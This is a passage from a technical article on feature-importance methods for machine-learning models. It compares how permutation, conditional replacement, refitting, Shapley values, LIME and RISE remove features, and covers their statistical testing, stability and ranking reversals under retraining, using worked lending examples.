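The real value and the conditional draw are independent samples from this distribution, so their difference has a variance of 0.38. A model refitted on $x_2$ alone predicts $1.9x_2$, because the best estimate of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $0.9x_2$. The old prediction minus the new one is then $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, which has a variance of 0.19.

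Half of each score from random draws comes from the randomness of the draws. If the tester averages the outputs over many draws before subtracting, permutation gives 1 instead of 2, and the conditional method gives 0.19. The difference between 1 and 2 therefore comes only from how the score is calculated, while the one between 1 and 0.19 depends on whether the method uses $x_2$ to infer the missing $x_1$.

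Each score correctly measures the effect of a different way of removing $x_1$. The baseline score measures how far predictions would move if the lender entered the average $x_1$ for everybody. The permutation score measures how far they would move if everybody got another person's $x_1$, as might happen if a database scrambled the column. The conditional score measures the same thing when the other person has the same $x_2$, so it covers only the information in $x_1$ that $x_2$ doesn't already provide. The refitting score measures how different the predictions would be if the lender had never collected $x_1$.

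*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, derives the same pattern for linear models in general. Its scores measure the rise in squared error, which equals the mean squared shift here because the model is correct.

Refitting can make two features each look almost worthless even when the model depends on nothing else. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score 0.19. Without both of them, the best prediction is always 0, so the shift is $x_1 + x_2$. Its variance is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$, which is 20 times either single score. Hooker and Mentch point out that the single scores don't determine the joint score. The most reliable check they know of is to remove features in pairs and retrain, which means training 45 more models for 10 features.

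### Inputs that never occur

In the example's data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.27% of cases. After permutation, they differ by that much in 34% of cases. Using the mean as the baseline produces such a gap in 18% of cases, while conditional draws keep the original rate.

This doesn't matter for $f = x_1 + x_2$, which adds the two numbers whatever they are, but it does for a flexible model, which learned from data and may not predict sensibly where there was none. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If the tester shuffles the pregnancy column, the score depends heavily on what the model predicts for pregnant men.

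They tested the effect with ten features whose true importance they knew:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations. The features were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and were independent, except that $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 in some runs. When all the features were independent, permutation importance gave the right order for all three kinds of model. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, the order was still right for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. In a variant of the test, more data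 reduced the error but did not eliminate it at high correlations, even with 5,000 cases.

To see why forests make this mistake, suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ merely tracks it. A tree sorts cases into groups by a series of splits, such as "$x_2$ above 0.5", and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each group. Because $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$, the forest ends up with splits on both. For a real case with both features at 0.9, every tree predicts about 0.9. Suppose the tester then shuffles $x_2$, and its value for this case becomes 0.1. Trees that split on $x_1$ still predict about 0.9, but trees that split on $x_2$ now predict about 0.1. If 30% of the trees split on $x_2$, the forest's prediction drops to about 0.66, although $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

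This explains why an irrelevant feature gets credit, but in the ten-feature test $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both relevant, and both got too much credit. Hooker and Mentch attribute the excess to the strong signal the two features share, which leads the trees to split on them more often. Neural networks have a different problem, which is that their predictions far from the data vary widely from one trained network to the next. The permutation score counts this variation as importance.

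The forest depends on $x_2$, and permutation measures that dependence correctly. The score is misleading only if readers take it to show how $x_2$ relates to the outcome, or how the forest will behave in the cases where it is used.

Other models can make much larger errors. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to 506 records of house values in Boston. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, gave an importance score of about 220, in squared thousands of dollars, while the variance of the house values is only 84. For one of the altered inputs used in a SHAP explanation of a record with a value of 8,800 dollars, the model predicted minus a million dollars. A random forest trained on the same data was barely affected, because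 its predictions are averages of real house values and can't leave the range of those values.

### Grey squares, leaves and rubble

People who test image models face the same problem. In *OASIC* (2026), a study of robustness, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt covered parts of car photographs with plain grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble, then had a classifier identify each car from 196 types. Vegetation and rubble lowered its accuracy much more than grey did, while smoke lowered it less than vegetation or rubble did. The researchers also mapped which regions of the image influenced the classifier most. These regions stayed mainly on the visible parts of the car when the mask was grey, but often moved to the mask when it was vegetation or rubble.

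Masks that cover the same area hide the same amount of the car, so the extra loss of accuracy must come from what the mask adds. A tester who replaces a patch with a piece of another photograph will measure the effect of losing the patch together with the distraction of the new content, and may report the distraction as importance. Grey distracts less, but a photograph with a grey hole is still unlike most training images, and a grey patch on a grey road removes almost nothing.

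Grey patches are unfamiliar to an ordinary classifier, so Gijzen and colleagues trained a set of classifiers, each on images with a different amount of grey masking. For every test image, they found the obstruction, painted it grey and chose the classifier trained for the amount hidden. This greatly improved accuracy on obstructed images. Training on grey masks would also make grey a better tool for removing features, but the explanation would then describe the retrained classifier and not the original.

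### Keeping the replacements realistic

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to draw conditional replacements for a table. An older method predicts the removed feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back. This can produce values outside the feature's possible range, so they first convert every feature to a normal distribution:

1. Replace each value by the normal score for its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
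2. Predict the removed feature's score from the scores of the other features, and record each case's prediction error.
3. Shuffle the errors among the cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original units.

In the example with $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, the prediction for $x_1$ is 0.9 and the error is 0.6. Replacing that error with another case's error of −0.2 gives a new $x_1$ of 0.7.

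Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the replacements follow the original distribution if the scores from the first step are jointly normal. On the ten-feature test, the method came close to the theoretical conditional scores for linear models and neural networks, but its results varied more for random forests. The test favoured the method, because the correlated features were built to satisfy the normality condition.

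On the Boston data, the new method cut the zoning feature's score from 220 to 0.72. A second method, which replaces features with artificial ones that imitate their correlations, has the same kind of guarantee but cut the score only to 54. Both methods are meant to keep the altered records realistic, yet their scores differ by a factor of 75, so the condition behind the guarantees probably doesn't hold for these data. A tester who tried only one method would have no warning of this.

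Zhu and Apley object to conditional scores even when the replacements are perfect, because the scores shrink as the correlation rises. In the example, $x_1$ has a conditional score of 0.38. An independent feature with half its coefficient would score 0.5 and so look more important. Their alternative, based on accumulated local effects, changes the feature only a little at a time:

1. Divide the range of $x_1$ into short intervals with equal numbers of cases.
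2. For each case, set $x_1$ to the lower end of its interval and then to the upper end, leave the other features alone, and record the change in the output.
3. Join these small changes end to end across the intervals, to get curves that show how the output changes as $x_1$ rises.
4. Take the variance of the curves as the score.

Every altered input stays close to a real one. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, all the curves are straight lines with a slope of 1, so the score is 1 regardless of the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

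In one test, Zhu and Apley trained three kinds of model on the same 10,000 simulated cases. Each model explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome. By design, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equally important and $x_3$ was less important. The correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ was 0.9.

| Model | Permutation scores for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Accumulated-effect scores for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
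| Neural network | 2.31, 2.32, 1.58 | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29, 2.04, 1.77 | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 |
| Random forest | 2.29, 1.87, 2.01 | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 |

Permutation ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$ for the random forest, while the accumulated effects gave nearly the same result for all three models. Here permutation underestimated the importance of one of the correlated features, but in the ten-feature test it overestimated it for both, so a tester can't correct the error by lowering the scores of correlated features. The new method took two or three seconds per feature, compared with up to a minute for 50 permutations.

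The third step is the weak point, because there is more than one way to join the small changes when the effect of $x_1$ depends on other features. A simpler rule that Zhu and Apley also tried gave $x_3$ a score of 1.77 in the random forest instead of 1.24, because it added up the forest's noise.

The two research groups also disagree about what a correct score is. For the ten-feature test with correlation, Borgonovo and colleagues take the true scores to be 0.033 for $x_1$ and 0.176 for $x_3$, because $x_2$ already supplies most of what $x_1$ adds. Under Zhu and Apley's standard, the two scores would be equal because the features have equal coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried their own score based on accumulated effects, which was the same for $x_1$ and $x_3$. This result is correct under Zhu and Apley's standard but ignores the correlation under Borgonovo and colleagues' standard.

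### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave this disagreement its usual name. A score that is true to the model reflects only what the model computes, while one that is true to the data also reflects how the features are related in the world. Papers on the subject often call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational".

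The dispute is sharpest for a feature that the model doesn't use. Let $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Removing $x_2$ on its own never changes the output, whatever the replacement. But SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values remove several features at once, restore them in every possible order and average the results. Janzing and colleagues work through the case where both features are 1:

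| | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with both removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output with only $x_2$ restored | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both restored | 1 | 1 |
| Score for $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score for $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, restoring $x_2$ implies that $x_1$ must be 1, so $x_2$ gets half the credit for an output it does not affect. Marginal replacement gives $x_2$ no credit, but it has to query the model with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, a combination that never occurs.

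This problem is unavoidable when one feature is an exact copy of the other. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give the same output for every input that can occur, so a tester can tell them apart only by using an impossible input. Whether the tester should care depends on whether the features will stay copies. If the values come from separate data feeds and one feed breaks, it matters a great deal which feature the model uses.

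Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. They treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output. Typing a different income into an application doesn't change the utilisation field, even if the two are closely linked in real life. The remaining inputs should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, as they do in marginal replacement. They add that the original SHAP paper defined its scores with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement only as a convenient approximation. They think the approximation was correct and that later attempts to improve on it made SHAP worse.

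The causal argument is strong if the aim is to explain the model itself, but the experiments add little to it. They compared both methods with the "true" contribution of each feature in a linear model, defined as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal replacement computes exactly this quantity for a linear model, so the comparison could not have favored the other method.

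According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argued instead for conditional replacement in risk management. They objected that marginal replacement tests a model on inputs that never occur in the data and can give implausibly large scores to correlated features, as it did for the Boston houses. Covert and colleagues also favour conditional replacement, because it is the only option that follows the ordinary rules of probability. Averaging a good model's output over the plausible values of a missing feature gives the best prediction from the remaining features. In the example, averaging $x_1 + x_2$ over the plausible values of $x_1$ gives $1.9x_2$, the same as refitting. The scores then measure how much information each feature supplies.

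Others criticize both. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) attributes the disagreement to indirect influence. Some researchers want a score to show that a feature acts through another, while others think it absurd to credit a feature that the model ignores. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the model's contribution from that of the links between features. In the table above, this split would attribute the whole 0.25 for $x_2$ to its link with $x_1$. Reporting the two parts separately seems better than giving a single number whose origin the reader has to guess.

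### Which removal for which purpose

Marginal replacement suits somebody who wants to debug a model or explain its decision. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one of the two types of score, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and recorded how quickly the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result, too, was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score is the effect of setting a feature to its average. It still shows a disadvantage of the other ranking for applicants, which is that some of the features near the top are ones the lender's model barely uses. If the model is flexible and the features are strongly correlated, accumulated effects are a safer way to measure how the model uses a feature.

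Conditional replacement is better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores also counted genes that the model had left out. But the researchers got a similar improvement with marginal scores by switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Tuning and training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

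Crediting unused features can also expose a proxy. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received some importance under conditional scores because it is related to features that were. An auditor could use this to check whether a lender's model reconstructs ethnicity from postcode and income. The auditor would have to word the result carefully, because an applicant who hears that ethnicity was "important" will think the lender entered it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

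Refitting is the natural choice for a company deciding whether to keep paying for a piece of data. Hooker and Mentch compared it with permutation for a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. They shuffled each feature in turn and refitted the forest, which makes the feature useless without changing the number of inputs. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but low after refitting, presumably because other features could take its place. A company that relied on the permutation ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful.

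Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that switching from ordinary (marginal) to conditional permutation changes what a score means. Comparing a marginal score with a conditional one would therefore be a mistake, even for the same model and data.

None of these methods can predict what would happen if an applicant really earned more. The applicant might also pay off debts, which would change utilisation, and the actual risk of default might change. Raskutti and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of importance, and call a feature causally null if setting it to any value in the real world would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Zhu and Apley illustrate the difference with scurvy. If a model predicts the disease only from how much citrus sailors eat, any of the removals above would show that it depends entirely on citrus. Yet sailors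 who drank boiled citrus juice still fell ill, because boiling destroys the vitamin C.

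## How do removals become importance scores, and how stable are they?

The simplest way to calculate importance scores is to remove features one at a time. This takes few queries, but misses features that can stand in for each other. Shapley values and similar methods catch these by removing features in many combinations, which takes far more queries. For a fixed model, repeated runs give similar scores if the tester makes enough queries. Retraining the model may change the scores a lot, even if its accuracy stays the same.

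### Three choices

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, each method combines three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. The behaviour may be the prediction for one case, the error of that prediction, or the average error over a dataset. The first two choices determine a value $u(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, which is the model's output, or the negative of its error, when only the features in $S$ are available. The summary turns these values into scores.

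| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | remove one feature |
| Permutation importance | marginal replacement | error over a dataset | remove one feature |
| LOCO (leave one covariate out) | refitting | error over a dataset | remove one feature |
| SHAP | marginal or conditional replacement | prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional replacement | error over a dataset | Shapley value |
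| LIME, for images | baseline value | prediction | fit a linear formula |
| RISE | zeros | prediction | average output when the feature is present |

Permutation importance and LOCO differ only in the first choice, and SHAP with conditional replacement and SAGE differ only in the second. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) arrange the methods on a grid in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter account of the framework, and note that every empty cell is a workable new method. They built and compared more than 60 of these for the longer paper. Two software packages can therefore disagree about importance because of any of the three choices, and a score is hard to interpret unless its report states all of them.

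Eight of the 26 methods return a set of features instead of scores, such as the smallest set that keeps the output above some level. When several features are correlated, these methods tend to pick one and leave out the rest.

### Removing one feature at a time

Write $D$ for the full set of features. The simplest score for feature $i$ is

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D\setminus\{i\}).$$

Permutation importance and LOCO apply this to the average error. With $L$ for the error of one prediction, $x_{-i}$ for the other features, $x_i'$ for the value of feature $i$ in a randomly chosen case, and $f_{-i}$ for a model refitted without feature $i$,

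$$\text{permutation}_i = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x_i', x_{-i}),\,y\big) - \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x),\,y\big),$$

$$\text{LOCO}_i = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_{-i}(x_{-i}),\,y\big) - \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x),\,y\big).$$

Removing one feature at a time understates a feature's importance when another feature can produce the same output. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (decline) if an applicant has a missed payment *or* a court judgment, and 0 otherwise. An applicant has both, so both inputs are 1, and the tester removes a feature by setting it to a baseline value of 0. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1 because the other is still present. Both features therefore score 0, and a lender that relied on these scores to explain the decision would have no reasons to give the applicant.

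Suppose a bank's model blocks a payment if it is large *and* goes abroad. For a large foreign payment, removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1.

Both problems arise because single removal tests each feature only while all the others are present. Removing features in pairs would reveal the lender's rule. But if the rule had three grounds for declining and the applicant met all of them, removing pairs would not change the decision either.

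### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. As in the earlier SHAP example, the tester restores the removed features one at a time, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it returns, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big),$$

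where $d$ is the number of features. Under the lender's "or" rule, whichever feature returns first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores ½. Under the bank's "and" rule, the feature that returns second gets the credit, and each again scores ½.

The same averaging helps with correlated features. In the earlier example of $f = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, removing either feature and refitting gave a mean squared shift of 0.19, while removing both gave 3.8. Whichever feature is restored first reduces the shift by 3.61, from 3.8 to 0.19, and restoring the second removes the remaining 0.19. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1.9, half of the total.

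Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Features that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. No other scoring method has all four properties, and Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete of the summaries. But the values are the same for "or" and "and", so they can't show whether two features are substitutes or are both needed. A tester can tell the two cases apart by also reporting the single-removal scores, which take little extra computation.

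LIME reaches its scores by a different route. It removes many random sets of features and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_d}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i\in S} b_i - u(S)\Big)^2 + \text{penalty}.$$

The coefficients $b_i$ are the scores, $\pi(S)$ is the weight given to each subset, and the penalty usually pushes small scores to zero. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit to the "or" rule is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Both scores are ½, but the formula gives 1.25 for the applicant, whose true output is 1. Covert and colleagues showed that other weights turn LIME into single removal or into Shapley values. Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can differ only because their settings differ.

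RISE, a method for images, hides each part of the picture with probability ½ and scores a part by the average output when it is visible:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[u(S)\mid i\in S\big].$$

RISE gives a positive score even to parts that the model ignores, so its scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Subtracting the model's average output when a part is hidden gives ignored parts a score of zero, and the result is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value.

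| Score of each feature | "or" | "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Restore one feature to an empty input | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, equal weights and no penalty | ½ | ½ |
| Banzhaf value | ½ | ½ |
| RISE | 1 | ½ |
| RISE, for a third feature that the model ignores | ¾ | ¼ |

### Counting the queries

When a baseline value replaces the removed features, each subset takes one model query per case. Removing one feature at a time requires querying the original input and one altered input per feature, while exact Shapley values, LIME and RISE require querying every subset.

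| | Queries | 10 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | $d+1$ | 11 | 31 |
| Exact Shapley, LIME or RISE | $2^d$ | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |

Random replacements multiply the number of queries. Permutation importance for 10 features, with 1,000 cases and 30 shuffles of each feature, takes 300,000 queries on top of the 1,000 for the original cases.

In practice, testers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With 30 features, each order takes about 30 queries, so 1,000 orders take about 30,000 queries instead of a billion. Sampling introduces error, however. Under the "or" rule, a feature's contribution in a random order is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is therefore 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. TreeSHAP is a faster, exact method for models made of decision trees, but it requires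 access to the trees, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

### Could the true importance be zero?

Even a useless feature will usually get a score slightly above or below zero, because the test cases are a sample. Lee and colleagues therefore test whether removing a feature has a consistent effect on the model's error. For each held-out case, they compare the original error with the average error over several perturbations. They then apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. They prefer it to the t-test because the changes in error are far from normally distributed.

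One of their tasks, predicting asthma attacks from health records, had 8,740 features and groups of features to test. At the usual 5% level, about 437 of these would appear important even if none were. Lee and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree, with broad groups such as diseases of the oesophagus near the top and single diagnoses at the bottom. They test a group's members only if the group itself passes. Within each group of $k$ members, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is at most $iq/k$, where $i$ is its position and $q$ is the accepted rate of false discoveries. The member with that p-value and all those before it pass. With four members, $q = 0.05$ and p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first two pass.

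Testing groups also helps when features are redundant. Neither the missed payment nor the court judgment would pass alone, but a group containing both would, because removing both changes the decision. The correct conclusion is that the model relies on the group. The procedure assumes that the p-values within a group are independent, which is doubtful when the group's features are correlated.

Lee and colleagues test one finished model. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, ask a question about the data instead. They define a feature's importance as

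$$\psi = V(\text{best model with all features}) - V(\text{best model without the feature}),$$

where $V$ measures how well a model predicts, for example by its accuracy. To estimate $\psi$, they train flexible models with and without the feature on part of the data and evaluate them on the rest. This is close to LOCO, with a confidence interval added. Two recent papers, *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) and *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026), build on this work.

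The usual confidence interval fails when the true importance is zero, because the two models converge on the same predictions as the data grow. The estimated importance and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. The test may then give false positives at almost any rate. Williamson and colleagues solve this by evaluating the two models on separate halves of the data, so the difference between them always contains some ordinary sampling noise.

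Suppose the model with the feature is right on 80% of 5,000 cases, and the model without it is right on 78% of another 5,000. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{5000}+\frac{0.78\times0.22}{5000}} \approx 0.0081.$$

The difference of 0.02 is 2.5 standard errors, above the 1.64 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But the method loses a lot of precision. If the tester had evaluated both models on all 10,000 cases, and exactly one model had been right on 6% of them, the standard error would have been only 0.0024.

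With enough data, an improvement too small to be useful can also be statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the importance exceeds a threshold that matters in practice. If the lender only cares about gains of more than one percentage point, the importance in the example exceeds that threshold by 0.01, or 1.2 standard errors, so the feature fails the test.

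### Small changes to the input or the model

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved limits on how far the scores for one prediction can move when the input or the model changes slightly. A Shapley value is an average of differences between pairs of outputs, so if a model update moves no output by more than $e$, it moves each difference, and therefore the average, by at most $2e$. The same limit applies to single removal and the Banzhaf value. For RISE, which averages outputs instead of differences, the limit is $e$.

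When the input changes, the limit depends on $L$, the steepest rate at which the model's output can change. With a baseline value or marginal replacement, moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the list of scores by a distance of at most $2Lr\sqrt{d}$. The lender's formula from the start (0.40, minus 0.05 for every thousand of income, plus 0.20 times utilisation) has an $L$ of 0.206. If income rises from 4,000 to 4,040, a change of 0.04 thousand, the limit is 0.023, but the income score moves by only 0.002. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too cautious, because they use the steepest slope anywhere rather than the slope near the case in question. Such a loose guarantee will rarely reassure a tester who could recompute the scores on a few slightly altered inputs.

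Conditional replacement has a weaker stability guarantee than the other two types of replacement when the input changes, because changing one feature also changes which replacements are plausible for the others. If the features nearly determine each other, the replacements can change abruptly. But conditional replacement has a stronger guarantee when the model changes, because only the outputs on realistic inputs have to stay close. The other two types also depend on outputs for unrealistic inputs, and a developer could alter those outputs to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

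The summaries also differ in how much errors in the outputs can affect the scores. Lin and colleagues measure errors by the square root of the sum of their squares. With ten features, single removal can produce errors in the scores up to 3.3 times as large as the errors in the outputs. Shapley and Banzhaf values average over more outputs, so their errors are at most 0.45 and 0.06 times as large, respectively. In experiments on wine quality and handwritten digits, Shapley values were more stable for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make a model's output less steep.

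### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

These guarantees cover models whose outputs are nearly the same. Two models can be equally accurate without meeting that condition, especially on off-distribution inputs. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici measure how much this matters. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{expected error with the feature's values shuffled}}{\text{expected error with the original values}}.$$

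A model's reliance on a feature is its error after that feature's values are shuffled, divided by its original error. A ratio of 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the error. The range of reliance runs from the lowest to the highest ratio among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

The three models below have errors within 5% of each other when the outcome is again $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, the correlation is still 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 1.

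| Model | Mean squared error | Error with $x_1$ shuffled | Reliance on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 1.05 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

An analyst who happened to train the first model would correctly conclude that $x_1$ matters little to that model, while one who trained the third would correctly conclude the opposite about theirs.

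The range can also provide evidence about a model that outsiders can't query. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici had its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the model. They trained their own models to predict the scores and calculated how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes, without a way to check, that at least one of their accurate imitations relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Their method works only for certain types of model, and they describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

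### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model's importance score is higher for one feature than for another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
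- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other.

The proof is short. Suppose one model scores salary above bonus, and another, trained the same way, scores bonus above salary. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking keeps that order for the second model, and is therefore unfaithful to it. The same argument applies if bonus comes first. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

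The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists for any two features in a correlated group. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the practical question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the distribution of the data. For any model that favours salary, there is then an equally accurate one with the roles reversed. If training is also random and not biased towards either feature, each order should occur half the time.

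Real features are seldom interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their importance ranking unstable. In 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable across retrained models because age contributed about three times as much. In simulated credit data, the order of income and credit score never changed despite a correlation of 0.98.

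To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In a boosted-tree model, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, they compared the features' average absolute SHAP values and counted how many models disagreed with the majority about the order. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed about at least one pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

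They describe 68% as a conservative estimate, because 20 models can miss a pair whose order changes just over 10% of the time. But the method can also overcount. If the true rate for a pair is 5%, there is still about an 8% chance that three or more of the 20 models will disagree with the majority. With 30 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is about 90%. This probably explains some of the steep rise with the number of features. A dataset also counts as unstable if the only pair that changes order is near the bottom of the ranking, where the order would not matter. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common, but 68% is not the share of datasets in which the main conclusion would change.

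Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% got a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. On a breast cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features, they retrained a neural network 20 times, and 87% of the pairs reversed order in more than 10% of the runs. To see how much of this came from sampling error in SHAP, they kept one network fixed and recalculated its scores 20 times. Only 11% of the pairs were then unstable, and this fell to 4% when they used 200 background cases for each calculation instead of 50.

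Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable, but the ranking can still change with the training data. Boosted trees trained with a fixed seed on different random samples of 80% of the breast cancer data had 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when only the seed changed.

The remedy they propose, called DASH, is to train $M$ models and average each feature's score:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_m).$$

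For interchangeable features, the averages converge and the tester reports a tie, which gives up completeness. With a limited number of models, the averages are rarely exactly equal, so the tester needs a rule for declaring ties. Under the paper's rule, a pair is tied, or "unstable", if the average difference between the two scores is less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie may only mean that the tester trained too few models to detect a real difference.

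The number of models needed depends on how large the true gap $\Delta$ between two features is compared with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap across models. To get the order right 95% of the time, the tester needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

That is 11 models if the gap is half a standard deviation, and 68 if it is a fifth. According to the paper's summary, 25 models bring reversals below 1%, but its detailed results show higher rates. In a test on simulated data, 25 models reduced the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 30% with 25 models.

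The paper's formulas for particular types of model are also rough. They assume, among other things, that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. For two equally useful features with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula for boosted trees predicts 5.3 times as many splits on the favoured feature as on the other. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof doesn't use these formulas.

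Averaging importance scores over several models shows what models trained in the same way usually rely on, so a scientist looking for predictors of a disease, or a company deciding which data to collect, should prefer the average. A rejected applicant, however, is entitled to an explanation of the model that made the decision, even if a retrained model would have relied on other information. A tester who can query only that one model cannot calculate the average.

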